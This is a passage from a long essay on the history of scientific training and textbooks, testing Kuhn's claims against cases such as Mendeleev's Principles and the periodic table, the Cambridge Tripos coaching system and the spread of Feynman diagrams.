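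In 1788, a year before the *Traité* appeared, Vicente de Seabra Telles, still a student at Coimbra, published the first textbook in Portuguese to reject phlogiston, according to *The terminological renewal of chemistry in the University of Coimbra from 1788*. In Spain, however, most chemistry textbooks at the end of the century were translations from French, as *Authors and translators of chemistry textbooks in Spain, 1788-1845* records. Translations from about 1788 included Fourcroy's early lessons and a book that Guyton de Morveau wrote with two colleagues in Dijon before he gave up phlogiston. Readers who learned the old theory and the new one from the same French chemists may well have thought the change was modest.

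Kuhn thought textbooks make revolutions look like additions, so a defender could say that these books are just what he predicted. But he was describing authors who write after a revolution, for students who never knew the old theory. The southern European authors were writing while chemists still remembered phlogiston, and some had taught it. They may have called the change partial because much of their work had not changed. A pharmacist could prepare a salt by his usual method and change only the label on the jar. To decide between these explanations, historians would have to compare what chemists did before and after the change, as well as what they wrote for students.

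### Whether the *Traité* was a classic

Kuhn's best defense is that he had counted the *Traité* as a classic, not a textbook. It presented new science, and chemists used it as a model for research. Lavoisier seems to have written the third part, on apparatus, for research chemists, since he said in the preface that chemistry might have advanced faster if his earlier papers had described his methods in more detail.

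But Lavoisier also said that he wrote his textbook for beginners, and schools used it that way. In 1809 the French authorities put it on a list of approved books for secondary education, along with works by Fourcroy and Berthollet. Maurice Crosland, a historian of chemistry, writes in *Propagation of the New Chemistry Beyond the Eighteenth Century* that the book was "in no way unique" among several textbooks of the new chemistry.

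The defense works less well for the other textbook writers of the 1780s. Nobody counts Seabra's book as a classic of chemistry, and Fourcroy's lessons of 1782 introduced students to an unsettled dispute among chemists. Dating the end of the revolution to 1787, when the new names appeared, could still make Chaptal fit Kuhn's timing. But that date does not help with Fourcroy or Seabra's generation of readers, who were learning from textbooks while leading chemists such as Priestley still believed in phlogiston.

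Kuhn needs a different defense in the case of Thenard, Orfila and the schoolteachers who followed them, and he has a fairly good one. They accepted Lavoisier's elements and most of his names, so their attempts to classify elements can count as puzzle-solving within his paradigm. Kuhn had also allowed that chemists could share the laws of combining proportions while disagreeing about atoms. But if rival textbooks could differ for decades over whether to teach atoms, students who compared two of them would have met the kind of disagreement that Kuhn thought science textbooks hid.

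## Mendeleev's textbook and the periodic system

French chemists who argued about atoms could not settle by weighing alone whether an oxygen atom is 8 or 16 times as heavy as a hydrogen atom. Stanislao Cannizzaro, who taught chemistry in Genoa, worked out how to explain the answer to his students and published an outline of his lectures in 1858. The outline influenced two textbook authors, Lothar Meyer and Dmitri Mendeleev, who each later arranged the elements by atomic weight in a periodic system, in which similar elements recur at intervals.

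### Cannizzaro's course and Meyer's book

Cannizzaro started from Amedeo Avogadro's neglected hypothesis that equal volumes of gases at the same temperature and pressure contain equal numbers of molecules. If this is true, the density of a gas is proportional to the weight of its molecules. Steam is nine times as dense as hydrogen, so if a hydrogen molecule weighs 2, a water molecule weighs 18. Analysis shows that oxygen makes up 16 of the 18. The same steps give 16 for the oxygen in a molecule of carbon monoxide and 32 for the oxygen in a molecule of carbon dioxide. Since no molecule containing oxygen had less than 16, Cannizzaro took 16 as the weight of the oxygen atom.

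Cannizzaro's outline does not look like the teaching texts Kuhn described. He wanted to lead his students along the path that had convinced him, a historical examination of chemical theories. He discussed why earlier chemists had not accepted Avogadro's idea, which was still in dispute when he was teaching.

Chemists met at Karlsruhe in 1860 to agree on atomic weights. They failed, but one of Cannizzaro's colleagues handed out copies of his outline. Meyer, a young German, later wrote that the scales fell from his eyes when he read it. Mendeleev also attended. According to Bensaude Vincent (2012), in *Le système périodique en perspective historique*, he often said the congress was the main thing that led him to the periodic law.

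Meyer used the new weights in *Die modernen Theorien der Chemie* (Modern Theories of Chemistry, 1864). One table in it arranged 28 elements, fewer than half of those known, in columns by valence (the number of hydrogen atoms that one atom of an element can combine with or replace), with weights increasing along each row. Meyer left a space between silicon and tin, which germanium later filled. He also put tellurium before iodine because of their valences, although tellurium was heavier by his figures. Chemistry World's *Dmitri Mendeleev's table was not the first* reports that Princeton historian Michael Gordin thinks Meyer's table was in a textbook because he mainly wanted to organize existing knowledge for teaching.

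### Why Mendeleev ran out of space

In October 1867, St Petersburg University appointed Mendeleev (1834–1907) to its chair of chemistry, and he began lecturing to first-year students. He later recalled looking through all the books and finding nothing to recommend to them. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP) summary of Gordin's *A Well-Ordered Thing* (2004), this was because most chemistry textbooks in Russian were translations, and the subject was changing so quickly that they were out of date when they appeared. Science First Hand's *Mendeleev* adds that he needed money because he was renovating a country estate and had a growing family. He later called new editions of his own textbook his main source of side income.

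The first installment of Mendeleev's textbook, *Principles of Chemistry*, came out in early summer 1868, and he finished the first volume around the end of that year. The Soviet historian Bonifaty Kedrov writes in *Mendeleev, Dmitry Ivanovich* that Mendeleev based his plan on a theory that grouped substances by how they combine with hydrogen. He began with hydrogen, oxygen, nitrogen and carbon and ended the volume with the halogens, which include chlorine and iodine. Bensaude Vincent describes how he introduced these elements through familiar materials such as water, air and common salt.

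This was a good way to teach beginners, but it took a whole volume to cover eight of the 63 known elements. Mendeleev had promised his publishers a second volume of limited length by 1869. According to Physics World, Gordin argues that Mendeleev therefore looked for a brief way to present the remaining 55 elements that would also show how they are related.

### How the table took shape

The second volume began with the alkali metals, such as sodium and potassium. These are chemically the opposite of the halogens but have similar atomic weights. A third family, the alkaline earth metals, comes just after them in atomic weight.

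| Halogen | Alkali metal | Alkaline earth metal |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine 35.5 | Potassium 39 | Calcium 40 |
| Bromine 80 | Rubidium 85.4 | Strontium 87.6 |
| Iodine 127 | Cesium 133 | Barium 137 |

The pattern depends on the new atomic weights. Chemists who used the older value of 20 for calcium would have put it before sodium (23) and far from potassium.

Historians disagree about how Mendeleev found the pattern. In Kedrov's account, he did it in a single day, 17 February 1869 by the Russian calendar (1 March in the West), when he was about to leave to inspect cheese cooperatives. He was wondering whether copper and silver should follow the alkali metals in his book. He compared the families by atomic weight, wrote the elements on cards and arranged them as in a game of patience. Bensaude Vincent also thinks the comparison of dissimilar families was decisive, because other chemists had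 looked mainly for resemblances. But Mendeleev wrote in 1869 that he had first arranged the lightest elements by atomic weight and noticed that their properties seemed to repeat.

In *Mendeleev, Dmitrii Ivanovich*, Nathan Brooks thinks Kedrov's story is weak. Nobody can securely date Kedrov's few documents to that one day, and Mendeleev's plans for the book show no hesitation about what should follow the alkali metals. Brooks argues that the discovery took well over a year and began while Mendeleev was writing the first volume, when he came to think that atomic weight was an element's most basic property.

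Brooks's dating is more convincing, because the table of February 1869 left a serious problem unsolved. Chlorine resembles bromine in most respects, but it resembles manganese, a metal, only in compounds that contain as much oxygen as possible, such as potassium perchlorate (KClO₄) and potassium permanganate (KMnO₄). Mendeleev did not know whether the elements themselves were alike or whether so much oxygen hid their differences, and he kept elements such as manganese apart from the families they partly resembled.

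By late 1870 Mendeleev had decided that the elements were alike. He grouped them by their highest oxides, from the alkali metals, which have two atoms for each atom of oxygen (R₂O), to the group of chlorine and manganese, which have two for every seven (R₂O₇). This let him fit nearly all the elements into one table, which he put in the second volume of the *Principles*. The page limits Gordin describes therefore help explain why Mendeleev needed a classification in early 1869, but not why he kept working on it for nearly two more years.

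### From a teaching aid to a prediction

Mendeleev ordered about 150 printed sheets of the first table, most of them in Russian, to send to other chemists. *The First Publication of Mendeleev's Periodic System of Elements* (2020) argues from newly discovered archival documents that Mendeleev recognized the table's importance while he was publishing it, and only then tried to establish his priority. Few others saw its importance. A colleague, Nikolai Menshutkin, presented the table to the Russian Chemical Society in March 1869 while Mendeleev was visiting cheese cooperatives. The society postponed the discussion and never returned to it.

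Mendeleev began to use the table to correct other chemists' atomic weights. Analysis showed that 4.7 parts of beryllium combine with 8 parts of oxygen. Most chemists thought beryllium oxide was Be₂O₃, which makes beryllium's atomic weight about 14, the same as nitrogen's. Mendeleev preferred BeO, which gives 9.4 and puts beryllium in the empty place between lithium and boron. He used the same kind of argument to raise cerium from 92 to 138, again accepting the measurement and changing the formula.

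He also left gaps for unknown elements. In November 1870 and in a long German article of 1871, he described the properties of several of them in detail. One, which he called eka-aluminium, belonged below aluminium in the table. Zinc has an atomic weight of 65 and arsenic 75, with two gaps between them. Spacing two elements evenly in between gives about 68 and 72, the values he published. In 1875 the French chemist Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran found a new metal and called it gallium.

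| Property | Mendeleev's eka-aluminium (1871) | Gallium as chemists measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic weight | About 68 | 69.7 |
| Density (grams per cubic centimeter) | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Melting point | Low | About 30 °C |
| Oxide | Two atoms of metal to three of oxygen | Ga₂O₃ |
| Likely way of finding it | Spectroscope | Spectroscope |

Lecoq de Boisbaudran at first measured gallium's density as 4.7. Mendeleev wrote that it should be about 5.9, and a purer sample confirmed this. But the table had not led him to the element, because Lecoq de Boisbaudran was following his own ideas about spectra and said he had not known of the prediction. Chemists later discovered scandium and germanium, which also matched Mendeleev's descriptions.

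Brooks points out that many of Mendeleev's other predictions were wrong, and that scholars disagree about how much the successes mattered. Stephen Brush found that discussion of the periodic law began to appear in journals and textbooks only after chemists had confirmed some of his predictions. Eric Scerri, a historian and philosopher of chemistry, thinks the predictions mainly drew attention to the law, which chemists then valued for how well it organized what they already knew. Scerri's view is compatible with Brush's evidence, which shows when chemists became interested in the law but not why they stayed convinced of it.

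### The dispute with Meyer

In 1868 Meyer drafted a larger table for a new edition of his book, but it became public only in 1895, after his death. In 1870 he published a system much like Mendeleev's in a leading German journal. He had seen only a German abstract of Mendeleev's work, which, according to Le Moyne College, translated "periodic" as "stepwise", and he thought Mendeleev had missed the main point. The two men argued about priority through the 1870s. According to Gordin's *The table and the word*, the dispute depended on whether European chemists counted publications in Russian.

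They also differed about what the system was for. In 1870 Meyer thought it would be premature to change accepted atomic weights on such uncertain evidence, while Mendeleev was already changing them. Gordin began a 2012 essay by saying that he had no idea who discovered the periodic system, and Chemistry World explains that he was questioning what it means to be first. Meyer had a good claim in 1864 if discovery means publishing a table of many elements, ordered by weight, in which similar ones recur, but Mendeleev's claim is much stronger if it means treating the pattern as a law that can show a measurement or a formula to be wrong. The Royal Society gave both men its Davy Medal in 1882, but Princeton University (2019) reports that Mendeleev eventually received the credit alone, partly because he defended his claim so aggressively.

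### Whether the textbook caused the discovery

Scerri (2015), in *The discovery of the periodic table as a case of simultaneous discovery*, counts at least six discoverers within about seven years, and not all of them were writing textbooks. John Newlands was an industrial chemist in London, and Alexandre-Émile Béguyer de Chancourtois was a French geologist. Science history museums and magazines often repeat that writing a textbook led both Mendeleev and Lothar Meyer to the periodic table, but chemists would almost certainly have found the pattern in the 1860s without Mendeleev's *Principles*. The main thing the discoverers shared was the reformed atomic weights, which had themselves spread through the outline of a course.

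But teaching did affect who took classification seriously. When Newlands presented his system to the Chemical Society in London, someone asked whether he had tried arranging the elements alphabetically. Science First Hand cites this as evidence that chemists considered classification a marginal subject. Unlike a researcher, anyone who had to write chapters on 63 elements could not ignore it. Bensaude Vincent adds that the growing number of chemistry courses made many nineteenth-century professors look for a classification. Having to cover every element also made it harder to leave out the awkward ones, as Meyer had in his table of 28.

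The textbook gave Mendeleev the occasion and much of the material for the table, but his philosophy of science better explains his predictions. French authors had the same teaching needs and accepted a convenient mixture of two classifications. Mendeleev thought that a law of nature allows no exceptions, so every misfit had to be a mistake or a sign of something unknown. He also distinguished an element from the substance a chemist can hold. He wrote that the atomic weight of carbon belongs to carbon, not to charcoal or diamond. Kaji (2002), in *D. I. Mendeleev's concept of chemical elements and the principles of chemistry*, argues that this idea of the element, which did not depend on speculation about atoms, made him confident enough to apply the law widely.

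### How much of this counts against Kuhn

Kuhn's defenders could call the *Principles* a classic, as Kuhn called Lavoisier's book. They could cite Mendeleev, who wrote in 1876 that it was "not a textbook but rather an account of the entire corpus of my concepts", and that he didn't follow it in his lectures. But chemists outside Russia learned about the system mostly from journals. Mendeleev said his 1871 German article was the main reason for his fame, so if any of his works was a paradigm in Kuhn's first sense, the article is a better candidate than the book.

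A better defense of Kuhn is that the periodic system was not a revolution. Chemists did not have to abandon a rival theory to accept it, and they could keep Cannizzaro's weights and almost all their analyses. Correcting the formula of beryllium oxide looks like the work chemists did after Dalton, when they spent a generation bringing measurements into line with his theory. If the revolution was the reform of atomic weights, Mendeleev wrote his textbook in its aftermath, as Kuhn expected of textbooks. Textbooks based on the periodic law came later still. Kedrov dates the first, also published in St Petersburg, to 1874.

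The case counts more strongly against Kuhn's view that textbooks address a body of problems and theory that researchers have already worked out. Mendeleev found a research problem by planning his chapters, and his table led to others, such as finding missing elements and redetermining doubtful atomic weights. This supports Hannaway's claim that arranging a subject for students can start new research, and is much better evidence for it than Libavius's recipes. It does not show that this happens often, because historians chose to study the *Principles* because of its unusual success.

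### The story in later editions

Mendeleev published eight editions of the *Principles* in his lifetime, according to *Dmitrii I. Mendeleev* (2009), and he changed how he explained the periodic law. In the first edition he suggested that similar elements might differ in their properties because of internal differences in the matter of their atoms. In the fifth (1889) he singled out mass as the cause. In the sixth (1895) he compared the law to gravitation, which scientists also accepted without an explanation because it worked.

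The order of presentation also made the discovery look more logical. The English edition of 1897 gives the periodic law its own chapter, the fifteenth. According to the chapter's opening paragraph, reproduced in Radboud University's *Bibliography*, the earlier chapters have shown that chemical reactions alone are "insufficient for accurately determining the relationship of the elements". Mendeleev then introduces atomic weight as the solution. A student would not guess from this that he had written the first volume before he had a table, or that his first table did not reconcile the two kinds of likeness.

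In his 1889 London lecture, *The Periodic Law of the Chemical Elements*, Mendeleev said that the ideas he presented to the Russian Chemical Society in March 1869 were already in his "just written" *Principles*, though he did not finish the book until early 1871. He also credited the Karlsruhe congress with preparing the way and mentioned Newlands and de Chancourtois. His account was tidier than the record, as Dalton's had been, but it included more of his predecessors than Kuhn would have expected.

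## Historians who put training at the centre of science (1991–2013)

Mendeleev said that he did not follow his own textbook in his lectures, so his students may have learned rather different chemistry than his readers did. A historian who wants to know how people become scientists has to find out what they did as students as well as what they read. From the 1990s, several historians of physics studied seminars, private coaching, examinations, problem sets and postdoctoral posts, and looked for their effects in the research that former students later published.

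Historians had already studied training in laboratories. According to Badino and Navarro, Jack Morrell argued in 1972 that Justus Liebig's chemistry laboratory at Giessen succeeded largely because of how Liebig organized his students' learning and work. Theory seemed different because theorists need no apparatus and publish their ideas in words and equations that anyone can read. In their introduction to *Cultures of Theory* (1998), Peter Galison and Andrew Warwick complained that historians treated theories as ready-made products belonging to no particular time or place.

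David Kaiser, a physicist and historian at MIT, made the same complaint in *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams* (2005). Kaiser recalls that the physicist George Gamow liked theoretical work because he could lie on a couch with his eyes closed and nobody could tell whether he was working. Kaiser thinks historians and philosophers took this joke too seriously. In his view, theorists since at least the middle of the twentieth century have spent most of their time calculating, a skill that somebody has to teach them.

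### Neumann's seminar at Königsberg

Olesko's *Physics as a Calling* (1991, reissued in 2019) is about the seminar that the physicist Franz Neumann ran at Königsberg, in East Prussia, from 1834. Neumann combined mathematical theory with exact measurement, which physicists had mostly kept apart, and his students became university physicists and secondary-school teachers. Olesko worked from the seminar's statutes, the cycle of Neumann's lecture courses and a directory of the students she could identify. She also traced the teaching careers of some of these students.

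Neumann's students solved problems, as Kuhn's do, but they also had to measure things and decide how far to trust the results. Their model was Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel, the Königsberg astronomer, who had measured the length of a seconds pendulum (one that takes a second for each swing) in the 1820s. Kuhn's student writes f = ma for a pendulum and finds that, for small swings, the period depends only on its length and on gravity. A student trained in Bessel's manner starts with this formula and looks for what it leaves out. A pendulum that swings five degrees to each side takes about 0.05 percent longer than the formula gives, so a clock regulated by it would lose about 41 seconds a day. Air also slows the pendulum, and if the rod is brass, a 10 °C rise in temperature lengthens it enough for the clock to lose another 8 seconds a day.

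The student had to calculate each of these constant errors and correct for it. The readings would still scatter a little, so the student used the method of least squares, which gives the value with the smallest sum of squared differences from the readings.

Olesko found that many of Neumann's students came to care more about the size of their errors than about finding new laws. Some were wary even of drawing a smooth curve through their results, because nobody had measured what lay between the points. Neumann was best known for his mathematical theories of light and electrical induction, so physicists who knew only his papers would have learned something quite different from him than his students did.

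Two of Kuhn's statements fit Königsberg badly. He thought students do little research before the dissertation, but Gustav Kirchhoff worked out his laws for electric circuits in 1845 while a student in the seminar. Kuhn also gave rules only a small part in training, but Olesko has pointed out that explicit rules often governed scientists' judgments about how to analyze data, which other scholars had attributed to unspoken skill. Least squares is a good example, because a teacher can write the whole procedure on a blackboard. Deciding which constant errors to look for takes more experience, which fits Kuhn's account better.

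### Coaching for the Cambridge Tripos

In *Masters of Theory* (2003), Warwick studied a much larger system of training. He asked how Cambridge came to produce so many mathematical physicists in the nineteenth century, and how their education affected the physics they did. Their degree depended on an examination called the Mathematical Tripos. Candidates who won first-class honors were called wranglers, and the top wrangler was the senior wrangler.

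According to lecture slides by Kaiser on MIT OpenCourseWare, Cambridge students disputed geometrical proofs aloud in Latin early in the century. By the middle of the century, they solved problems silently on paper against the clock. Tripos candidates therefore had to practice writing out solutions quickly rather than defending proofs. College lectures did not provide enough of this practice, so students paid private coaches.

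The most successful coach was Edward Routh, who was senior wrangler in 1854, when Maxwell came second. Routh taught small classes several times a week, set them timed problems, marked their answers and showed them model solutions. More than two dozen of his pupils became senior wranglers. The Physics World review of Warwick's book describes a feedback loop between the Tripos and the coaching. As coaches prepared students for last year's hard problems, examiners had to invent harder ones, often taking them from research. Stokes's theorem, which physicists still use, first appeared in print as a question in the 1854 examination for another Cambridge prize, for which Routh and Maxwell were both candidates.

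Warwick also described how the students rowed or took long walks in the afternoon so that they could keep up many hours of mathematics a day.

Warwick used Maxwell's *Treatise on Electricity and Magnetism* (1873) to examine how much a book could teach by itself. Its first readers included some of the best-trained mathematicians in Britain, and many of them found it very hard to follow. For some years they relied partly on lectures by William Niven, a Trinity College mathematician, and partly on Routh, who taught the sections that could help with Tripos problems.

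### Einstein's paper in Cambridge

In 1905 Einstein published a paper on the electrodynamics of moving bodies, which physicists now regard as the beginning of special relativity. He did without the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Science Focus' *How British scientists inspired and ensured Einstein's place in history* repeats an exchange from 1910, in which the German physicist Wilhelm Wien told Ernest Rutherford that no Anglo-Saxon could understand relativity. Rutherford replied that they had too much sense. Warwick looked for an explanation of the British response to relativity in how Cambridge physicists had learned their subject.

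They already had a theory that dealt with many of the same problems. Joseph Larmor, the senior wrangler of 1880, held that matter is made of electrons, which are structures in the ether. By 1900 he had argued that a body moving through the ether at speed v contracts along its direction of motion by the factor √(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. The Earth's orbital motion would shorten its diameter by about 6 centimeters. Larmor thought that the forces between electrons caused the contraction. Einstein derived the same factor from the way observers in relative motion measure lengths and times, without saying what bodies are made of. Someone who had learned Larmor's theory could accept Einstein's equations and treat his paper as another contribution to the theory of the electron.

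Ebenezer Cunningham, a former senior wrangler, read it this way and kept the ether. In 1909 he and another senior wrangler, Harry Bateman, extended Einstein's result using inversion, a technique Tripos students learned for problems about electric charges. The student chooses a center and a fixed length a, and moves every point at distance r from the center to distance a²/r. If a is 10 centimeters, a point 5 centimeters out moves to 20. This turns the solution of one problem into the solution of another. A result about a flat metal plate, for instance, becomes a result about a sphere. Cunningham and Bateman applied inversion in four dimensions, with time as the fourth, and found that Maxwell's equations keep their form.

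This is very close to what Kuhn meant by a similarity relation, since they saw Einstein's transformations as like a method they had practiced for an examination. Physicists still use the result.

Warwick compared Cunningham with Norman Campbell, who trained as an experimenter at Cambridge's Cavendish Laboratory and welcomed relativity as a reason to give up the ether. The comparison is useful because the two men differed in training but not in university or nationality. But it is only one pair, and Cambridge training can't fully explain why people read Einstein as a theorist of the electron. German physicists who had never studied for the Tripos also spoke of a "Lorentz–Einstein" theory in those years, as if Einstein had only added to the electron theory of the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz. Warwick makes a stronger case that training shaped the use of the method of inversion, which Cunningham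 and Bateman would have been much less likely to try without their coaching.

According to Physics Today's review of *Masters of Theory*, Warwick wants physicists to stop thinking their subject was in crisis or stagnant around 1900. In his account, Einstein was a young theorist contributing to a flourishing field. If Warwick is right, relativity fits poorly with Kuhn's view that a crisis usually comes before a revolution. The case also complicates Kuhn's claim that rewritten textbooks make revolutions invisible. Cunningham could miss the revolution without reading a rewritten textbook, because Einstein's equations fitted the theory he had learned.

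General relativity entered the Cambridge curriculum through teaching. The astronomer Arthur Eddington wrote a report on it in 1918, followed by books and courses, and examiners then began to set questions on it. Warwick also found specialties that had disappeared from Cambridge although no new theory had refuted them. Cambridge had stopped teaching and examining them. Kuhn's explanation that a paradigm ends when a rival defeats it does not cover these cases.

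### How Feynman's diagrams spread

Kaiser's *Drawing Theories Apart* (2005) follows the spread of Feynman diagrams from one group of physicists to another. Richard Feynman described them in the spring of 1948 at a private meeting of 28 theorists in Pennsylvania. The theorists were working on quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of electric and magnetic forces, in which two electrons repel each other by exchanging photons, the particles of light.

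Electrons can exchange any number of photons, and a complete calculation would have to include every possibility. Each additional photon makes a contribution about 137 times smaller, so theorists hoped to stop after the first few. But even the first correction could run to hundreds of terms, and it was easy to lose one. Feynman drew a picture for each possibility, with straight lines for electrons and a wavy line for each photon. Every line stands for a mathematical expression, and every point where a photon line meets an electron line adds a factor of the electron's charge. A physicist draws all the diagrams with a given number of photons (nine for two electrons exchanging two photons), translates each into an expression and adds them up.

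Feynman's audience did not understand him. Freeman Dyson, a young Englishman studying at Cornell, learned the method by talking to Feynman for months, including on a drive across the country. He also spent part of that summer with Julian Schwinger, who had solved the same problems without diagrams. Dyson showed that the two approaches were equivalent. In 1949, before Feynman's own papers appeared, he published step-by-step instructions for drawing and translating the diagrams. From then on, any physicist with access to a library could read how to use them.

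That autumn Dyson had moved to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where J. Robert Oppenheimer was increasing the number of young theorists on temporary posts. Dyson's group of 12 spent much of the term in one office because a new building was late. He taught the others the diagrams and organized joint calculations. Within a couple of years they had left for jobs elsewhere, where they taught the diagrams to their own students. Kaiser traced them through letters, the acknowledgments in dissertations and every article with Feynman diagrams in the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal.

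| Feynman diagrams in the *Physical Review*, 1949–1954 | Kaiser's count |
|---|---|
| Authors who used them | 114 |
| Articles by the Institute's postdocs, or by students and colleagues they had trained | More than four-fifths |
| Authors who were graduate students or postdocs when they began | More than 80 percent |
| Articles that applied them to nuclear particles and forces | More than half |
| Articles that used them for successive corrections in quantum electrodynamics, their original purpose | Fewer than 20 percent |

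All but two of the remaining authors had dealt directly with Feynman. Older physicists rarely took up the method, and departments with no connection to the Institute ignored it for years. Fritz Rohrlich, one of Dyson's first pupils at the Institute, advised a student at the University of Pennsylvania to change his dissertation topic or leave graduate school, because nobody in town could teach him the method.

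Kaiser explains this by tacit knowledge, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for skills that people cannot fully put into words. In 1775 Priestley warned his readers not to expect to perform his experiments at the first attempt, since only practice would teach them the many small precautions. Theorists have the same trouble. In 1947 Enrico Fermi could not reproduce a calculation that Hans Bethe had published until the two met and talked, even though both were experts in the field and had worked together during the war.

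The counts alone do not prove that a lack of skill kept departments outside the network from using the diagrams. A student whose adviser used them also received a suitable problem and some reason to think that solving it would help him find a job. Those departments may also have been less interested in this kind of physics. The Soviet Union provides a better test, because the Cold War cut off most contact with American physicists. *Spreading the tools of theory* (2004), by Kaiser, Ito and Hall, compares how theorists in the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union learned the technique. A small Soviet group learned it from print and could do one kind of calculation competently, but didn't find new uses for the diagrams as the Americans did. Soviet physicists began using the diagrams in large numbers only after face-to-face meetings resumed in the mid-1950s.

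*The power of a good idea* fitted epidemic models to the idea's spread in the same three countries. It found that, unlike people with an ordinary infection, physicists kept the idea for a long time and had organized themselves to spread it. This agrees with Kaiser's history, but such models assume that ideas spread by contact, so a good fit adds little to his argument that contact was necessary.

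The training also did not guarantee correct answers. In 1949 two members of Dyson's group, Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll, used the diagrams to calculate the strength of the electron's magnetism and got 1.001147, in units where the simplest theory gives 1. The figure agreed very well with the latest measurements. Eight years later other physicists found several algebra mistakes that had affected the fifth decimal place.

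### One diagram, several meanings

Most physicists used the diagrams for particles that interact far more strongly than electrons do. For nuclear forces, the number corresponding to 1/137 was somewhere between 7 and 57. If it is 10, each additional exchange makes a contribution ten times larger. The most complicated diagrams then matter most, so nobody could get a usable answer by calculating only the simplest ones. Feynman told Fermi in 1951, "Don't believe any calculation in meson theory which uses a Feynman diagram!"

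Theorists kept drawing the diagrams anyway and found other uses for them. Kaiser describes groups that disagreed about what the lines meant. At Columbia, Kroll's students translated diagrams into mathematics by Dyson's rules. At Rochester, Robert Marshak and his students used them largely as pictures of collisions, to work out which new particles took part in which reactions. In the early 1960s, Geoffrey Chew's group at Berkeley tried to build a new theory of nuclear particles on the diagrams and to discard the theory from which Dyson had derived his rules. Kaiser says that, with practice, one can look at a physicist's diagrams and guess where he or she trained.

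Textbooks also presented the diagrams differently. The diagrams in Marshak's *Meson Physics* (1952) picture physical events, whereas a 1955 textbook by Josef Jauch and Rohrlich has a table matching each line and corner with its mathematical factor. Smeenk writes in *Tools without Theories*, a review of Kaiser's book, that textbooks typically introduced the diagrams long before deriving Dyson's rules. Some physicists, including Gerard 't Hooft and Martinus Veltman, held that the diagrams come before the mathematics. Homework often required students only to draw the right diagrams for a problem, without writing the equations.

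These textbooks disagreed about what a basic tool represents, which goes against Kuhn's claim that competing textbooks share a conceptual structure. They may have disagreed because nobody had a satisfactory theory of nuclear forces until 1973, so Kuhn could have answered that he expected less uniformity in an unsettled field.

Smeenk, who admires the book, thinks Kaiser overstates the diagrams' importance. He asks whether physicists needed the diagrams or only found them convenient. In Chew's work, for example, the main innovation may have been the use of complex analysis, a branch of mathematics, and the diagrams only a helpful accompaniment. He does not think the order of topics in a textbook proves much, since authors need not teach the most fundamental thing first. He also rejects Kaiser's suggestion that "theories" are a poor unit for the history of physics, because Newton's theory of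 gravitation remained the same theory when physicists began to use new equations to work out its consequences. These objections affect Kaiser's claims about the diagrams' importance more than his account of how people learned to use them.

### What these historians kept from Kuhn

Olesko, Warwick and Kaiser all agree with Kuhn that people become physicists by working on problems until they can handle new ones. Kaiser cites Kuhn on exemplars and adds that textbooks seldom explain adequately how to extend a solution to another case. All three deny that books alone can teach this skill, but Kuhn had allowed for help from teachers. These historians therefore support the transmission claim more than they oppose it, and their detailed evidence is better than anything Kuhn provided.

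They also treated training as having its own history. In his review of the essay collection *Pedagogy and the Practice of Science*, Oliveira says that Kuhn's remarks on education, though pioneering, give a monolithic and ahistorical picture of it. In the HPS Podcast episode *David Kaiser on 'Scientific Training'*, Kaiser pointed out that the equations of quantum theory barely changed in thirty years, while its teaching changed drastically. Many of the theory's founders had studied some philosophy at school, and they discussed the meaning of quantum theory in lectures and textbooks. After the Second World War, teachers in many countries cut these discussions and tested students on their ability to calculate.

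Kaiser connects this change in the United States with the growing number of students. Four years after the war, American physics departments were awarding three times as many doctorates a year as at their prewar peak, and problems with a definite answer suited crowded classes. In Kuhn's terms, physicists trained before and after the war shared the symbolic generalizations of quantum theory but had learned different exemplars. Kuhn's account allows for such a difference, but he did not look for its causes in enrollments and budgets.

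### Kuhn, Foucault and the docile student

*Pedagogy and the Practice of Science* (2005), which Kaiser edited, extended this work to fields such as electrical engineering, quantum chemistry and the design of nuclear weapons. One contributor, Karl Hall, wrote about the Soviet *Course of Theoretical Physics* by Lev Landau and Evgeny Lifshitz. In the last chapter, Kaiser and Warwick looked for a general theory of training and proposed combining Kuhn's ideas with Michel Foucault's.

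In *Discipline and Punish*, Foucault described how institutions from the eighteenth century onward shaped people by controlling their space, time and movements. In schools, teachers watch pupils, judge them against a norm and examine them. This understandably appealed to Warwick, because the students he studied followed a strict daily routine, sat timed papers and were ranked in a published order of merit.

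Badino and Navarro, who report that its authors nicknamed the proposal "Foukuhnian", explain its two parts. First, Kuhn's emphasis on acquiring skill fits well with Foucault's view that power helps to produce knowledge as well as suppressing it. Second, Foucault thought that small everyday practices can give people new abilities and so bring about historical change. Routh's weekly problems illustrate this well, since hundreds of young men became able to solve in minutes what would have taken earlier mathematicians far longer. Foucault therefore gives historians a way to ask where a form of training came from, which Kuhn had taken for granted.

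Kuhn's and Foucault's ideas do not fit together perfectly. Foucault avoided sciences like theoretical physics because he thought that connecting them with politics and economics would be "an excessively complicated question". Badino and Navarro add that he said almost nothing about textbooks and that, unlike Kuhn, he wanted to pass judgment on modern society.

Suman Seth, who studied Arnold Sommerfeld's teaching in Munich, raised a more serious difficulty in 2010. He argued that disciplining "cannot produce people who themselves produce new knowledge", which is what distinguishes researchers from students. Both Kuhn and Foucault describe a teacher who shapes an obedient pupil, and neither explains well how the pupil comes to challenge the teacher.

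Seth's objection is too strong as a claim about new results. Kirchhoff found his circuit laws in a seminar, and Cunningham and Bateman found a new property of Maxwell's equations by using an examination technique. Kuhn would have called such work normal science and would not have been surprised that training produced it. The objection has more force when applied to people who want to replace a framework. Chew tried to do so with a tool he had learned from colleagues, which suggests that training can supply the means of rebellion. But other theorists learned the same tool and did not rebel, so their training cannot explain why he did.

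Badino and Navarro propose paying more attention to the knowledge that teachers and students work on, and studying teaching during scientific upheavals as well as in quiet periods. In their view, new ideas begin in isolation, and scientists must compare them piece by piece with established knowledge before anyone can call the result a new paradigm. A textbook author who tries to fit a new idea into an old subject does the same work. They also cite Nancy Nersessian, who studies scientific thinking and holds that students learning a theory must construct new concepts by the same kinds of reasoning scientists used to create it.

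If Nersessian is right, students are less docile than Kuhn and Foucault suggest, and becoming a researcher is a smaller step than they suppose. But Badino and Navarro's evidence comes mostly from textbook authors, who were already established physicists. A student reconstructing quantum theory also has a teacher who knows where the reasoning should lead and can correct mistakes, which Planck did not have in 1900.

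## Readers, publishers and nations as influences on textbook content

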